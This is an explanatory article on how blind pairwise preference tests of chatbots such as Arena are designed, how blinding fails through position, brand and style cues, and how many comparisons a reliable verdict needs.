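# Blind pairwise preference tests for chatbots: design, sample size and the limits of small trials

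## What is a pairwise preference test?

A pairwise preference test compares two chatbots by asking people which one's replies they prefer. A judge sees two replies to the same prompt, one from each chatbot, and picks one. The tester repeats this with other prompts, and usually with other judges, then counts the picks. AI companies use these tests to try out unreleased models, journalists to tell readers which chatbot is worth paying for, and public leaderboards to rank hundreds of models. The test is blind if the judges don't know which chatbot wrote which reply.

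The best-known blind test runs on Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, such as a request for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler, and gets replies from two unnamed models. One reply might be four firm sentences, and the other might have a subject line, a paragraph on tenants' rights and a friendly close. The visitor can vote for A or B, or choose "tie" or "both are bad," which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, added for people who are unsure. Visitors can also send a follow-up message to the same two models before voting. After the vote, the site shows both names and draws new models for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains.

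A comparison, which Arena calls a battle, consists of one prompt, two replies from different models, and one person's verdict on them. It is decisive if the judge picked one of the replies. In the data that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, conversations on Arena averaged 1.3 turns, so most verdicts rested on one prompt and one pair of replies. Visitors can also vote on two models they chose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only blind votes count toward the leaderboard.

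On November 22, 2026, the leaderboard for ordinary text chat held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). The company's chief executive put the total for the whole platform, which also ranks image and video generators, at more than 82 million votes in mid-2026 (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). The 427 text models form 90,951 possible pairs, so the text leaderboard averages about 100 votes per pair. The votes are spread very unevenly, since many old models presumably left the site before the new ones arrived, and Chiang and colleagues deliberately steered votes toward pairs of similar strength.

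### Why choose and not score?

People use rating scales differently, so a score out of 10 can mislead even though it looks more informative than a choice between two replies. Suppose Ana gives most decent replies an 8 and Ben gives them a 6. If Ana scores model X and Ben scores model Y, X comes out two points ahead only because of who scored it. A testing firm can reduce this problem by training its raters on a written rubric, but that isn't possible on a website open to anyone. Chiang and colleagues give this as their reason for asking visitors to choose between replies. When Ana sees both replies herself, her generosity applies to both and doesn't affect her choice.

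Software can mark a multiple-choice exam, but Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Chatbot Arena*, the blog post that launched the site, that it is hard to write a program that grades answers to open-ended questions. The same group had earlier used another model, GPT-4, as the grader, but for Arena they used people.

Choosing between replies also has drawbacks. A vote doesn't record how strong a preference is, so a judge who finds A slightly nicer and a judge who finds B dangerously wrong each add one vote for A. Votes are also relative, so a model can win most of its comparisons against a weak rival and still write poor replies. The "both are bad" button recovers a little of this missing information.

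Whoever runs the test must also decide how to count ties. In arena-style rankings, a draw usually adjusts both models' ratings, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes. AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of one of Arena's public datasets, codes a win as 1, a tie as one half, and either a loss or a "both bad" as 0. A simpler method is to leave ties out and count only decisive comparisons. The choice can change how a result looks. If model A wins 40 comparisons, model B wins 30, and 30 end in ties, A has won 57% of the decisive comparisons but only 40% of all comparisons. A careful report therefore gives the number of ties alongside the win rate.

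### From handwriting to chatbots

Psychologists were using paired comparison long before computers existed, mostly for qualities that can't be measured directly. In an experiment from the 1910s, described in *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons*, Barrett had people judge weights by heaviness, handwriting by excellence, and statements by how firmly they believed them. Barrett wanted to know whether comparing pairs worked better than sorting the whole series in order. Sorting takes less work, because ten specimens make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

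The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the theory in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He assumed that a person looking at a specimen of handwriting has some reaction to it, and that this reaction varies from one look to the next. Someone who prefers one of two specimens on one occasion might therefore prefer the other on another occasion. These reversals become rarer as the difference in quality grows, so you can measure that difference by counting how often people prefer each specimen.

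A year after publishing his law, Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that it applies ideally to one observer who makes several hundred judgments of every pair. Arena is close to the opposite, since by January 2024 it had 243,329 votes from 90,051 people, an average of fewer than three each.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simple formula for such data. Each item has a positive number, its strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 should beat an item of strength 2 in 60% of comparisons. Because each item needs only one number, results from some pairs also yield predictions for pairs that nobody has compared, which greatly reduces the labor problem. Arena computes its rankings with a version of this model. Bradley came to the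 subject through sensory testing, where tasters try to tell samples apart, and textbook examples still draw on the senses. Agresti (1992) introduces the method with wine-tasters comparing brands of chardonnay and fashion designers feeling which of two fabrics is softer.

Machine translation researchers had the same difficulty. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and judges who scored translations for fluency and accuracy often disagreed. For about a decade from the late 2000s, the organizers of the field's main annual competition asked judges to rank rival translations of the same sentence, then broke the rankings down into pairs. In 2017 the competition went back to scores, using a 100-point scale and a statistical correction for harsh and lenient judges. Corrected scores can therefore also handle differences like the one between Ana and Ben, but the correction requires enough scores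 from each judge to identify the harsh ones.

By the early 2020s AI companies were collecting pairwise choices in bulk, largely to train their chatbots. Chiang and colleagues list one such dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with 338,704 conversations and only 143 people. Arena let anyone judge. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since become a business that sells evaluations to AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Its first results, from May 3, 2023, covered nine models and 4,700 votes cast by visitors in about a week. Nine models make 36 pairs, so there were about 130 votes per pair, slightly more than the average in 2026. The leader was Vicuna-13B, which the Berkeley group had built. In November 2026 it ranked 393rd of 427, and six of the other eight original models held the last six places.

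### What changes from one comparison to the next

Thurstone's observer could change verdicts on the same two pieces of handwriting. Chatbot comparisons have more sources of variation, including the prompt. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, and AIMS Lab notes that the same prompt almost never turns up for two different pairs of models. Because models have different strengths, two sound tests can produce different winners if their mix of prompts differs. Suppose judges prefer model A to model B on 90% of coding prompts but only 40% of writing prompts. A wins 65% of the time in a test with equal numbers of each, but loses to B with 45% in a test where one prompt in ten is about code and the rest are about writing.

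Judges also differ. A tenant who wants to send the boiler email immediately may prefer the short version, while one who expects a fight may want the paragraph on rights. LMArena told its users that "everyone votes differently." The mix of judges depends partly on who chooses to take part. Of the conversations that Chiang and colleagues analyzed, 77% were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and each other language made up less than 2%. Results from that group may not apply to Japanese speakers asking about Japanese tenancy law, for example.

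A chatbot writes a reply one word fragment at a time, usually picking each fragment partly at random from the likely candidates. The same prompt can therefore produce a crisp email on one try and a rambling one on the next, or a program that runs and then one that crashes. The judge votes after seeing only one of the many replies each chatbot could have written, so comparing two chatbots takes many more replies than one from each.

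The votes in a pairwise preference test are a sample from a much larger set of possible comparisons. The full set includes every prompt that a given group of people might type, every member of that group as judge, and every reply the two models might give. Nobody can run all of these comparisons, so a test runs some of them and uses the results to estimate what the full set would show. The estimate applies only to the kinds of prompts and people that the test drew on.

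### The statistical terms, with a coin

A pairwise preference test is like a series of coin tosses, where heads means the judge picked model A and tails means the judge picked model B. If every comparison uses a new prompt, a new judge and new replies, each decisive comparison is like one toss of the same coin. This holds even if A is strong on some prompts and weak on others, because the chance of heads already includes that variation. The analogy is less accurate when one person casts many of the votes or the same prompt is used repeatedly.

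A model's win rate is the share of decisive comparisons it wins against a given rival. If model A wins 60 of 100, its observed win rate is 60%. Its true win rate is the share it would win across all possible comparisons. The preference margin is how far the true win rate is from 50%, so a true win rate of 60% is a margin of 10 percentage points, not the 20-point difference between 60% and 40%.

Observed and true preference rates rarely match exactly. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads exactly 50 times in only about 8% of attempts, and fewer than 45 or more than 55 times in more than a quarter of attempts. Results for two equally popular chatbots would vary in the same way, so a score of 56 to 44 in a test of 100 decisive comparisons is common even when there is no underlying preference.

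The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the two models were equally preferred. For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin give a split of 60 to 40 or worse, in either direction, about 5.7% of the time, so the p-value for a 60-to-40 split is 0.057. By a common convention, researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. A 60-to-40 split falls just short of that threshold and a 61-to-39 split meets it, which is a good reason not to take the threshold too seriously. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the models are equally good, but it can't be, because its calculation assumes that they are equally preferred.

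A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which true win rates fit the data reasonably well. For 60 wins in 100, a standard 95% interval runs from just under 50% to just under 70%, so the chatbots could plausibly be tied or one could have a big lead. The 95% refers to how often the method produces an interval that contains the true rate. If a thousand people each tossed the same bent coin 100 times and calculated an interval, roughly 950 of those intervals would contain the coin's true rate, and the other 50 or so people would have no way of knowing that theirs had missed.

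The opposite error is to miss a preference that exists. A test's power is the probability that, with a given number of comparisons, it detects a preference of a given size. For example, 100 coin tosses must produce at least 61 heads to give a p-value below 0.05. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time reaches that threshold in about 46% of attempts, and one that lands heads 55% of the time does so in fewer than one in seven. Finding no clear winner in 100 comparisons therefore does not show that people like the two chatbots equally, because a test of that size misses a true preference rate of 60% slightly more than half the time.

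## How is a blind comparison designed, and when does the blinding fail?

Comparing the verdicts to coin flips is valid only if nothing except the two replies affects them. If one chatbot's replies always appear on the left, or the judges know which company made which chatbot, the result may be biased, and running more comparisons will make it more precise without removing the bias. A tester therefore has to decide how judges will see the replies before deciding how many judges to recruit.

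### Same prompt, same conditions

Both chatbots should get the same prompt, word for word, with the same attachments and earlier messages. Suppose a journalist asks one chatbot for "an email to my landlord" and the other for "a firm, polite email to my landlord in under 100 words." The second reply will probably be better whichever chatbot writes it. Each test should also start in a new chat with memory switched off, because a chatbot that has stored details about the journalist's broken boiler has an advantage in writing the email.

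A chatbot's settings can also affect the result. Many models can use more or less computing time on a reply, and Arena ranks these versions separately. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has different entries for gpt-5.5-high and gpt-5.5-instant, and even for copies of one image generator that ran on different companies' servers. It may be impossible to match settings exactly, since one company's "high" may not mean the same as another's. A tester who wants to know which product to buy can reasonably leave each chatbot on its default settings, as most customers presumably do, and say so when reporting the result.

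Test designers can easily overlook the effect of speed. If the replies appear on screen as the models write them, the judge sees which one finishes first and may favor it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts its rankings for loading time, length and formatting. A small test can avoid the problem by waiting until both replies are complete before showing them.

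The tester also needs a rule for prompts that a chatbot fails to answer. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which AI models rank one another's anonymous replies. The procedure leaves out cases where a model doesn't answer, which the paper acknowledges may bias the results. For example, if chatbot A crashes on the hardest fifth of the prompts and those are left out, judges see A only on prompts it could handle. In a test meant to guide buyers, a crash should probably count as a loss.

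### Left or right

Judges sometimes choose a reply because of where it appears, which is known as position bias. Suppose 20% of judges always click the left-hand reply, while the other 80% read both replies and prefer model A 60% of the time. If A is always on the left, it wins 68% of comparisons. If A is always on the right, it wins only 48% and seems worse than the other model.

The usual precaution is to randomize which model appears on each side before every comparison. In this example, A then wins about 58% of comparisons, so the test gives the right winner. The hurried judges still click on the left, but their votes now split evenly between the models. This pulls the win rate toward 50% and makes a real preference a little harder to detect.

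Tossing a coin to decide which model goes on the left in each comparison can leave a short test unbalanced. In 20 comparisons, one model or the other appears on the left at least 14 times in about 12% of tests. To prevent this, the tester can put A on the left in ten comparisons and on the right in ten, then shuffle the order. If several judges see the same pair of replies, each judge needs a separate shuffle. Otherwise every judge sees model A's landlord email on the same side. *A Consensus-Based Framework* also uses a separate shuffle for each judge.

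### Who knows which is which

Hiding the names keeps a judge's opinion of a company out of the verdict. The replacement labels should be neutral, and their assignment to the chatbots should vary. If "Model B" means the same chatbot throughout the test, a judge who liked B's first two replies may start favoring B on reputation. The data-labeling company Surge AI avoided this in a blind test of two OpenAI models by randomizing the labels "Model A" and "Model B" for each conversation.

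Judges should learn the names only after voting, so that they can't change a vote that embarrasses them. How long after depends on the number of models in the test. Arena reveals the names after every vote, but it draws the next pair from a large pool. In a test of two chatbots, a judge who sees the names after the first vote learns how each one writes, which makes every later vote less blind. It's better to wait until the judge has finished the whole series.

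Even an honest tester can bias the result. A tester who knows which reply came from a favorite chatbot might ask that chatbot for a second attempt because the first "looked like a glitch," or count a mumbled "the first one, I suppose" as a clear vote for it. Double blinding hides which model wrote which reply from both the tester and the judges, and drug trials use it for the same reason.

On a voting website, software can assign the sides and record the clicks, so nobody has to handle the replies. A person working at home can ask a friend to paste the replies into a document as A and B and keep the key, a list of which model wrote which reply. Nobody opens the key until the tester has settled every verdict, including the doubtful ones. The friend should also use the first reply each chatbot gives, since choosing the best of three attempts would reintroduce the bias.

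### How much can a name change a verdict?

The cleanest way to measure a brand effect would be to show two groups of judges the same pair of replies, with one reply labelled ChatGPT for the first group and Gemini for the second. Nobody seems to have published exactly that experiment with human judges. Several come close, but their results don't all agree.

In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) wrote answers to 30 short math problems and asked 103 people whether each answer was correct. They labeled half of the answers "ChatGPT" and half "Computer," choosing at random which set of problems got which label. People accepted 68.0% of the answers labeled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labeled "Computer" (p = 0.002).

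The gap came mainly from simple sums, such as three apples plus four apples, rather than from trick questions. In an earlier check without labels, 35 other people had accepted every one of the simple sums. The name ChatGPT couldn't have raised acceptance any further, so the label "Computer" probably made people doubt correct answers. Expectations can evidently lower a rating as well as raise it, even when the reader could check the answer in a second.

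Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, had participants choose between two fictional chatbots, one with five stars for performance and a poor energy grade, the other with three stars and a good energy grade. Whichever they chose, they chatted with the same model, GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 people who saw the energy grades, the 68 who chose the three-star chatbot reported lower satisfaction than the five-star group (a median of 5.33, against 6.00) and rated quality lower (5.00 against 5.33).

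Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, and it may well be one, but the participants picked their own label. People who give up two stars to save energy may generally rate chatbots differently from other people, and the experiment can't separate that difference from the effect of the stars. Assigning the labels at random would have separated the two.

A name can also make no measurable difference. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced either as the American "DiscoveryAI" or as the Chinese "ZhengheAI." Both were GPT-4o. Before the conversation, people had less of one kind of trust in the supposedly Chinese model, the kind they might place in a person. But it changed their minds about as much as the supposedly American one did. The study measured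 persuasion rather than preference, and each participant talked to only one chatbot. A name might matter more when two replies are close and the judge needs a reason to choose.

The best-designed evidence about choosing between two texts is indirect, because the labels were "human" and "AI" rather than the names of rival chatbots. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story about a bus ride in 99 styles. They took 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation, had GPT-4 write its own version in each style, and asked 556 people which version matched the style better. They randomly assigned each participant to see no labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

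Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time, a small but statistically clear lead. With the same texts correctly labelled, its share fell to 47.8%, and with the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text was presented as Queneau's, it rose to 61.5%. Correct labels lowered GPT-4's share by 7.5 points, enough to erase its lead.

Other experiments with labels found similar effects. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people who saw no labels slightly preferred AI-written texts, but people who saw labels tended to prefer texts marked "Human Generated," even when the label was false. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people gave advice an average rating of 3.91 when it was labeled as human and 3.60 when it was labeled as AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

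The labels "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" probably sway most people less than the labels "human" and "AI", though they could strongly sway fans of one company. But the leading chatbots are often close in quality, so even a modest brand effect could decide which one wins.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's texts under true and false names. In one case, Claude's score fell from 60% to about 18% when its text carried Gemini's name. These results are weak evidence about people, because labels may affect AI models more. When Haverals and Martin also gave their task to 13 AI models, swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 points for people.

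### Votes cast in the middle of a chat

In 2026, Arena faced a new difficulty with blinding. Besides its blind battles, the site lets visitors pick a model by name and chat with it. In March, Arena began converting 10% of these chats into battles. The visitor's next message went to two randomly chosen models, and the visitor voted on their replies. On May 12, Arena announced that these votes would count toward its leaderboards. The new votes considerably increased the daily total, and their prompts were longer, harder and more often about code.

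They also had two biases. Visitors favored the model on the left and models from the same organization as the one that had replied earlier in the chat. For example, someone who had been talking to one of Google's Gemini models was more likely to vote for a Gemini reply.

Arena kept the votes and corrected for both biases in the Bradley–Terry model behind its rankings. In this model, a chatbot of strength 3 has odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5, against a chatbot of strength 2, and each correction multiplies those odds by another factor. Suppose appearing on the left multiplies a chatbot's odds by 1.2. The stronger chatbot then wins 64% of the time on the left (odds of 1.8) and 56% on the right (odds of 1.25), instead of 60%. If sharing an organization with the earlier turns multiplies its odds by another 1.3, it wins 70% of the time when it has both advantages (odds of 2.34).

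These factors are invented, but Arena's software estimates the real ones from the votes, along with the strengths. If sides are assigned at random, strong models appear on the left as often as on the right, so strength can't explain extra wins for left-hand replies, and the software attributes them to position. It can estimate the organization factor by comparing Gemini models' results in chats that began with a Gemini model to their results against similar rivals in other chats. The ranking then uses only the strengths, 3 and 2 in this example, as if both replies had appeared under neutral conditions. Arena describes its extended rating model as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, in which the factors become terms that the software adds together.

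A correction like this removes the average bias. If position bias is stronger for long replies than for short ones, applying one factor to all votes will undercorrect the long replies and overcorrect the short ones.

The advantage for models from the same organization also has more than one possible cause. Visitors might recognize the style of the chatbot they had chosen and vote for it out of habit, which would be a failure of blinding. Or the models might write better replies when a related model wrote the earlier turns.

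Some evidence supports the second explanation. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined votes from 2025, when visitors could continue a conversation after voting and the winning reply became part of the history given to the next two models. Gemini models won less often from the second vote on, but the decline was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the previous winning reply had also come from a Gemini model. OpenAI's models showed no consistent pattern. This evidence is not conclusive, because visitors had by then also seen the previous winner's name and might have recognized a similar reply.

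Whether to remove this advantage depends on the ranking's purpose. On a general leaderboard, it would reward companies whose models many visitors had already chosen to chat with, so Arena had good reason to remove it. Someone deciding whether to switch chatbots halfway through a long project might want to keep it, because the current chatbot's ability to continue its own work is among the things they would lose. Scale AI faces a similar choice with its leaderboard, which asks users in the middle of a chat to compare their current model with a random opponent. Any benefit from the earlier turns therefore always goes to the current model.

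Arena counts only blind votes, so it also has to discard some that were not really blind. Its video leaderboards launched in August 2025 on a Discord server that revealed the models' names after two votes on the same pair of videos, and Arena used only the votes cast before the names appeared. Arena also uses an AI model to read each conversation and flag attempts to get the models to identify themselves, such as "What is your name?" In July 2025 Arena reported that such prompts affected less than 4% of votes. This filter doesn't catch visitors who recognize a chatbot by its style without asking.

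### When the style gives the model away

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and retired its predecessor, GPT-4o. So many users complained about the new model's coldness that the company brought GPT-4o back a day later. That month, an anonymous developer put up a website where people could compare the two models blind. According to VentureBeat, visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked one of two unlabeled replies in each, and learned at the end which model they had favored.

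The developer gave both models the same instruction to write short replies without formatting, explaining that it was otherwise "too easy to see which one is which." The site also used a version of GPT-5 that didn't reason before answering.

These choices strengthened the blinding, but they also changed what was being compared. The uniform format may have isolated the models' basic language ability, as VentureBeat argued, but many of the complaints were about style. One Reddit user had been used to a cheerful little paragraph and instead got "literally one sentence." When both models have to be brief, that difference largely disappears. A person could prefer GPT-5 on the website and still prefer GPT-4o in daily use, because the website never showed GPT-4o writing the way it normally did.

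In Surge AI's test, which also compared GPT-4o with the chat version of GPT-5, the models replied live to evaluators' prompts. The evaluators described each model's personality under 13 headings, such as tone and emotional intelligence, then gave written reasons and an overall preference on a seven-point scale. A live conversation can show more of what people like or dislike about a chatbot, but it also gives an experienced user more clues about which one it is. Testers can use natural replies to find out which product people would enjoy using, and uniform ones to compare the content of the writing.

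VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the voting website's users preferred GPT-5, but this was based on users who had posted their results on social media, and they may not represent everyone who took the test. Suppose 1,000 people took it and split evenly. If 10% of those who preferred GPT-5 posted their result and 8% of those who preferred GPT-4o did, readers would see 50 posts for GPT-5 and 40 for GPT-4o, and would conclude that GPT-5 had won.

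Experts can recognize chatbots too. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared answers about medication from physicians and from ChatGPT. The answers were unlabeled, but the evaluators could reliably tell who had written them, which the paper calls a "de facto unblinding." They judged the physicians' answers to be better. They had also co-written the paper, so they had their own expectations about the result. Research on public leaderboards, including *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, finds that outsiders can often work out which model wrote an unnamed reply.

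Recognizing the author matters because people seem to rate a text according to who they think wrote it. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, people read replies written by therapists or by ChatGPT, guessed the author and rated the reply. ChatGPT's replies averaged about 30 when readers thought a therapist had written them and 25.5 when they thought ChatGPT had. For the therapists' replies, the averages were 28.8 and 22.7.

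Those numbers could reflect the effect of the guess on the rating, but the influence could also run the other way. Someone who finds a reply warm and wise may conclude that a therapist wrote it. Haverals and Martin avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random. *When ELIZA meets therapists* recorded people's own guesses, so it can't show how much of the difference came from prejudice and how much from the replies.

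Raters could also sometimes identify the source in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), in which ten people chose between human and machine texts in three languages. They generally preferred the human text when they could clearly identify it, and leaned toward the machine text when they couldn't. But texts that are easy to identify may also differ more in quality, and with ten people the pattern is only suggestive.

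AI judges may respond to style in much the same way. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to 200 medical questions, including their own. The models favored their own answers even with the names hidden, and showing the names made them slightly less biased. The paper attributes this bias to features of the answers such as style and formatting. If so, hiding the names leaves most of the bias in place.

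A tester can check the blinding by asking judges, after they vote, which model they think wrote each reply. If they are right about half the time, the blinding probably held. If they are right 80% of the time, many of them may have known which model was which. But judges can also guess correctly without recognizing a model's style, for example if GPT-5's replies are better and judges assume that the newer model wrote the better reply. Asking judges how they could tell helps to separate recognition from guessing. A judge who says "it always opens with a compliment" has recognized the chatbot, while one who says "it was the better answer" has probably guessed.

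## How many comparisons are needed before a preference is reliable?

Even a well-blinded test can produce the wrong winner by chance. The number of comparisons needed to make that unlikely depends mostly on how strong the preference is. If people prefer one chatbot 70% of the time, about 50 decisive comparisons will usually reveal it. At 55%, it takes nearly 800, and at 51%, close to 20,000. A tester can calculate these numbers with a short formula before collecting any votes.

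### Where the numbers come from

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the observed win rate and the true one. When the true rate is near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. For 100 comparisons, that is 0.5 / 10, or 5 percentage points.

A result is significant at the usual 5% level if the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. With 100 comparisons, that is 9.8 percentage points, so the win rate must be at least 59.8% or at most 40.2%.

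Suppose model A's true win rate sits exactly on the threshold. Half of all tests would land above it and half below, so the power would be only 50%. For a power of 80%, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The margin therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

margin = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / √n

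Solving for n, the number of decisive comparisons, gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × margin²) ≈ 1.96 / margin²

The two numbers in the parentheses are the z-values (distances in standard errors) for significance and for power. The second 1.96 is 7.85 divided by 4, and it matches the z-value for significance only by coincidence. The margin is a fraction, so 5 points is 0.05. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the formula becomes n ≈ 2.63 / margin².

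| True win rate | Margin | Decisive comparisons for 80% power | Decisive comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 point | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 2 points | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 53% | 3 points | 2,180 | 2,920 |
| 55% | 5 points | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 10 points | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 15 points | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 20 points | 49 | 66 |

Detecting a margin half as large takes four times as many comparisons, because the random scatter in the results must also be half as large. For example, in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 5, or 5% of the tosses. In 400 tosses, it typically differs from 200 by about 10, or 2.5% of the tosses. The difference only doubles when the number of tosses quadruples, because runs of heads and tails partly cancel.

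The same formula gives a test's minimum detectable effect, the smallest margin it can detect with 80% power. With n comparisons, this is 1.40 / √n, or 14 points for 100 comparisons and 4.4 points for 1,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests calculating it before deciding whether a test is worth running.

Miller's own formula, for tests that score models on a set of questions, has the same form but uses the variance of the score differences in place of the 1/4 used for near-even votes. In Miller's example, that variance is 1/9, and detecting a 3-point difference in scores takes 969 questions. Detecting a 3-point preference margin takes 2,180 votes because a single vote has a higher variance.

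These numbers are approximate because the formula uses a bell curve, while the count of wins follows a binomial distribution. NIST's *Sample sizes required* notes this for the same type of calculation. The error is small except in very small tests. For example, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* planned on about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power, and the formula gives 117. Tests of five, ten or twenty comparisons need exact calculations. The formula also assumes votes are independent, so repeated votes from one person raise the number needed.

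### Most evaluations with human judges have been too small

Language software researchers knew about the problem of small samples before chatbots became popular. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented at a major conference in 2019. In 69% of them, people had rated 100 items or fewer.

Most of these studies used three raters per item and a rating scale, so the table above doesn't apply directly. Card and colleagues simulated such studies, using several large datasets to estimate how much raters and texts vary. With typical variation, three raters and 100 items could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least a fifth of the scale. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argued that such studies are even less able to detect differences,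 because researchers often treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. In their simulations, methods that used only the order of the ratings were better at finding small differences.

Even a large number of judgments may not show which of two systems is better. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) studied 4,004 comparisons between machine translation systems at Microsoft, with about 600 human judgments of each system. For most language pairs, fewer than half of the comparisons produced a significant difference. Wei and colleagues concluded that some differences between good systems cannot be detected on any realistic budget.

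Small tests also exaggerate the differences they find. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer system B. A test with 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, and a test with 25 people detects it about 30% of the time. With 25 people, B needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, for a p-value below 0.05, so any test of that size that finds B significantly ahead overstates its support by at least 7 points.

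### How close are real chatbots?

The table is useful only if you know roughly how large real margins are. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimated them from two public sets of votes, one from Arena and one on MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions. Lee left out ties, calculated the margin for each pair of models, and used the formula to find how many decisive comparisons would give 90% power. The analysis covered 15 pairs from MT-Bench and the 34 Arena pairs that had at least 200 decisive votes.

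| Position among the pairs, from closest to most lopsided | Arena margin | Arena comparisons needed | MT-Bench margin | MT-Bench comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the way | 8.2 points | 395 | 4.7 points | 1,175 |
| One quarter of the way | 19.0 points | 73 | 18.7 points | 75 |
| Halfway | 32.1 points | 26 | 28.5 points | 32 |

In this table, the better model in the median Arena pair won 82% of decisive votes, and 26 comparisons would have been enough. This doesn't support Lee's abstract, which describes small margins as the usual case. Near-ties, which Lee defines as margins of 10 points or less, make up 17.6% of the Arena pairs, and the median near-tie needs 506 comparisons.

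That 17.6% is 6 pairs out of 34, and one more pair would have made it 21%. The 8.2-point margin is also uncertain, with Lee's 95% interval running from 5.7 to 18.6 points. A 5.7-point margin would require about 810 comparisons, and an 18.6-point margin about 76.

The models are also old. Lee cites a 2023 paper for both datasets, and the Arena votes released that year were cast from April to June, according to *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* by LMSYS, the research group then running Arena. Those votes covered 20 models, including GPT-4 and Claude-v1, and the MT-Bench votes covered six, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. Wide margins are unsurprising among models that differ so much in quality. The margin between two leading chatbots in 2026 is probably much smaller.

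Lee found that near-ties were more common in a dataset of votes on computer code, where 27 of 66 pairs (41%) were within 10 points of an even split, and somewhat less common in one of votes on images (14.2%). These shares are rough because some pairs had as few as ten decisive votes. With ten votes, two equally preferred models would land within 10 points of an even split only about two-thirds of the time.

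### Can a better choice of prompts reduce the number?

Suppose one prompt in ten is about code, and judges prefer model A on 80% of those and have no preference on the rest. A's overall win rate is then 53%, which takes about 2,920 comparisons to detect with 90% power. With coding prompts alone, A's win rate is 30 points above 50%, and about 30 comparisons are enough. But this smaller test only shows that people prefer A for code, not that they prefer it overall by an amount that matters.

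If A instead has the same 3-point lead on every type of prompt, moving votes from one type to another doesn't help. Lee calls this the diffuse case and argues that no allocation can make up for having too few votes. The best policy is to divide the votes among types of prompt in proportion to their share of normal use.

Lee's proof concerns the worst case, in which the whole difference between the models lies in a type of prompt the tester neglected. Proportional allocation guards against this because it neglects no type. Lee also shows that a two-stage test can do better when the difference is concentrated in a few types. The test first tries a few prompts of every type, then assigns the remaining votes to the types with the largest margins.

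Lee tried the two-stage test on the existing votes from Arena and MT-Bench. Arena's prompts almost never repeat, so Lee grouped them into broad types, for example by language. On Arena the test did no better on average and sometimes did worse. On MT-Bench it raised the average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, so it would still miss nearly every difference.

Lee also concludes that curated question sets such as MT-Bench produce wider margins than open-ended ones. A comparison at equal numbers of votes supports this, but the budget table shows narrower margins for MT-Bench in all three rows. A tester therefore can't count on curated prompts to make a small test sufficient.

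Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google, report much larger savings in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*. They ranked models using about 7% to 22% of the total evaluation budget. Their method treats votes as bets. For example, a tester could start with an imaginary dollar on model A and another on model B. Each vote multiplies the preferred model's stake by 1.2 and the other's by 0.8. If A is no better than B, the chance that A's stake ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks. The tester can therefore stop as soon as either stake reaches $20.

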